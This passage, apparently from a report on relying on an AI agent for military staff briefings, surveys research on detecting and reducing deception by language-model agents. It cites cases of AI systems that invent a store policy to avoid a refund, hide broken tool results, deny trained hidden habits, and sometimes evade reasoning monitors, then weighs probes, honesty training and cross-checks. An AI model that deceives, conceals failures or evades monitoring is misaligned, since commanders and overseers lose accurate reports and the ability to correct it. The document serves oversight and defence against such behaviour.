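(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680 briefings.

Lynch and colleagues ran their simulations 20 times per model, which is enough to show that a behavior recurs but far too few for this comparison.

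### Honesty training

Developers can try to make the model itself more honest by rewarding honest answers in training, but the measured gains are sometimes small. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents in situations where honesty conflicted with a business's interests. In one case, an agent invented a store policy to avoid paying a refund. Training toward honesty lowered one model's deception rate from 21 percent to 17 or 18 percent, and training toward business goals raised it to between 23 and 25 percent. The test was small, so the researchers treat these figures as indicating only the direction of the effect.

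Larger efforts by developers have had better but uneven results. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to deceive less. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it never concealed that a document did not exist online, while the other ten models concealed this in 42.5 to 82.5 percent of cases. But when the file-reading tool was broken, GPT-5 hid the failure 62.5 percent of the time, the average for all 11 models. It may have learned to be honest about only some kinds of failure.

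Progress on honesty can also reverse between versions, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions and reward correct behavior in further training. A headquarters should therefore test each new version for honesty, using the kinds of briefing that headquarters produces, before the commander relies on it.

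Another approach is to adjust the model's internal activity while it writes. In the Llama experiment, researchers found a pattern associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one. Its MASK score rose from 46.2 percent to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, above the original model's 56.3 percent. But it still gave misaligned answers 20.8 to 24.2 percent of the time, compared with none before fine-tuning.

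### Detectors that read internal activity

If the corps runs the model on its own servers, it can also look for signs of lying with a probe, a small program that examines the model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is being honest.

Probes detect lies well when researchers tell a model to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on varied writing styles had an AUROC (or AUC) of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper leaves open whether probes would work on lies nobody asked for.

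To study a similar question, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden habit and deny it. One model assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings to match, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Without that check, the researchers could not have ruled out that a model had only learned to repeat a false sentence, a weakness that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also describes.

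The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements correctly passed. Detectors that did not read the model's reasoning scored 0.81–0.85 on lies told under instruction, but only 0.50–0.65 on lies the models had been trained to tell. A second language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

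That method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell it to.

Newer probes look better. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the probes scored an AUC of at least 98 percent on politically motivated falsehoods in all but the smallest model, but only 63 percent on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The two papers use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

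Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms, because most of what the agent writes is presumably true. Suppose it makes 200 statements a day to the commander and his staff, and two are lies. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier study and found that its probe caught 73.2 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest statements. At those rates, the corps would get

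2 × 0.732 ≈ 1.5 correct alarms a day

198 × 0.01 ≈ 2 false alarms a day.

An officer could check three or four alarms, but that probe's figures came from lies told on instruction. A detector that caught 65 percent of lies and wrongly flagged 35 percent of honest statements would produce 1.3 correct alarms and 69 false ones, and the staff would soon ignore it.

If an agent's inputs lead it to believe in a northern division that doesn't exist, it isn't lying when it includes that division in its count, so even a perfect lie detector would miss the error.

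### Checking reports against other sources

The corps can also check what the agent says without knowing what it believes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software that regrades an agent's work and compares the result with the agent's claim of success. This can prove that a claim was false, but not that the agent knew it was. The commander mainly needs to know that the bridging equipment is late, so this kind of check would serve him better than a probe.

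One simple check is to count the files the agent has opened, which Smyth and colleagues did from the record of tool calls, without asking the agent. The corps's software could add a line to every briefing, such as "The agent opened three of the five engineer reports from the past 48 hours." This would catch the most common kind of misleading report in their experiment, but not an agent that opened all five reports and misreported them. A count like theirs can also overstate how much the agent read, because they counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line.

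Ordinary software should do the counting and compare arrival times. Judging whether a paragraph leaves out something important may take a language model, but the mislabeling experiments show that a model used as a judge can knowingly give a wrong answer. It would be safer not to tell the judge what its verdict will lead to.

Staff can also question the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the substituted file out of its summary but admitted to it when the project leader asked specific questions. After each briefing, a duty officer could ask which reports the agent had read, which it had left out and whether any contradicted the briefing. One admission in a simulation is weak evidence that questioning works, so the officer should check the answers against the log.

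The deception complicates these checks because the record used for checking may be false. If the agent warns the commander that the northern division may not exist, software that compares the warning with the signals log will find the division there and mark the warning as wrong. The corps would have to check such claims against something the deception had not affected, such as the supply depot's own count of fuel issued, or send the disagreement to a cleared officer.
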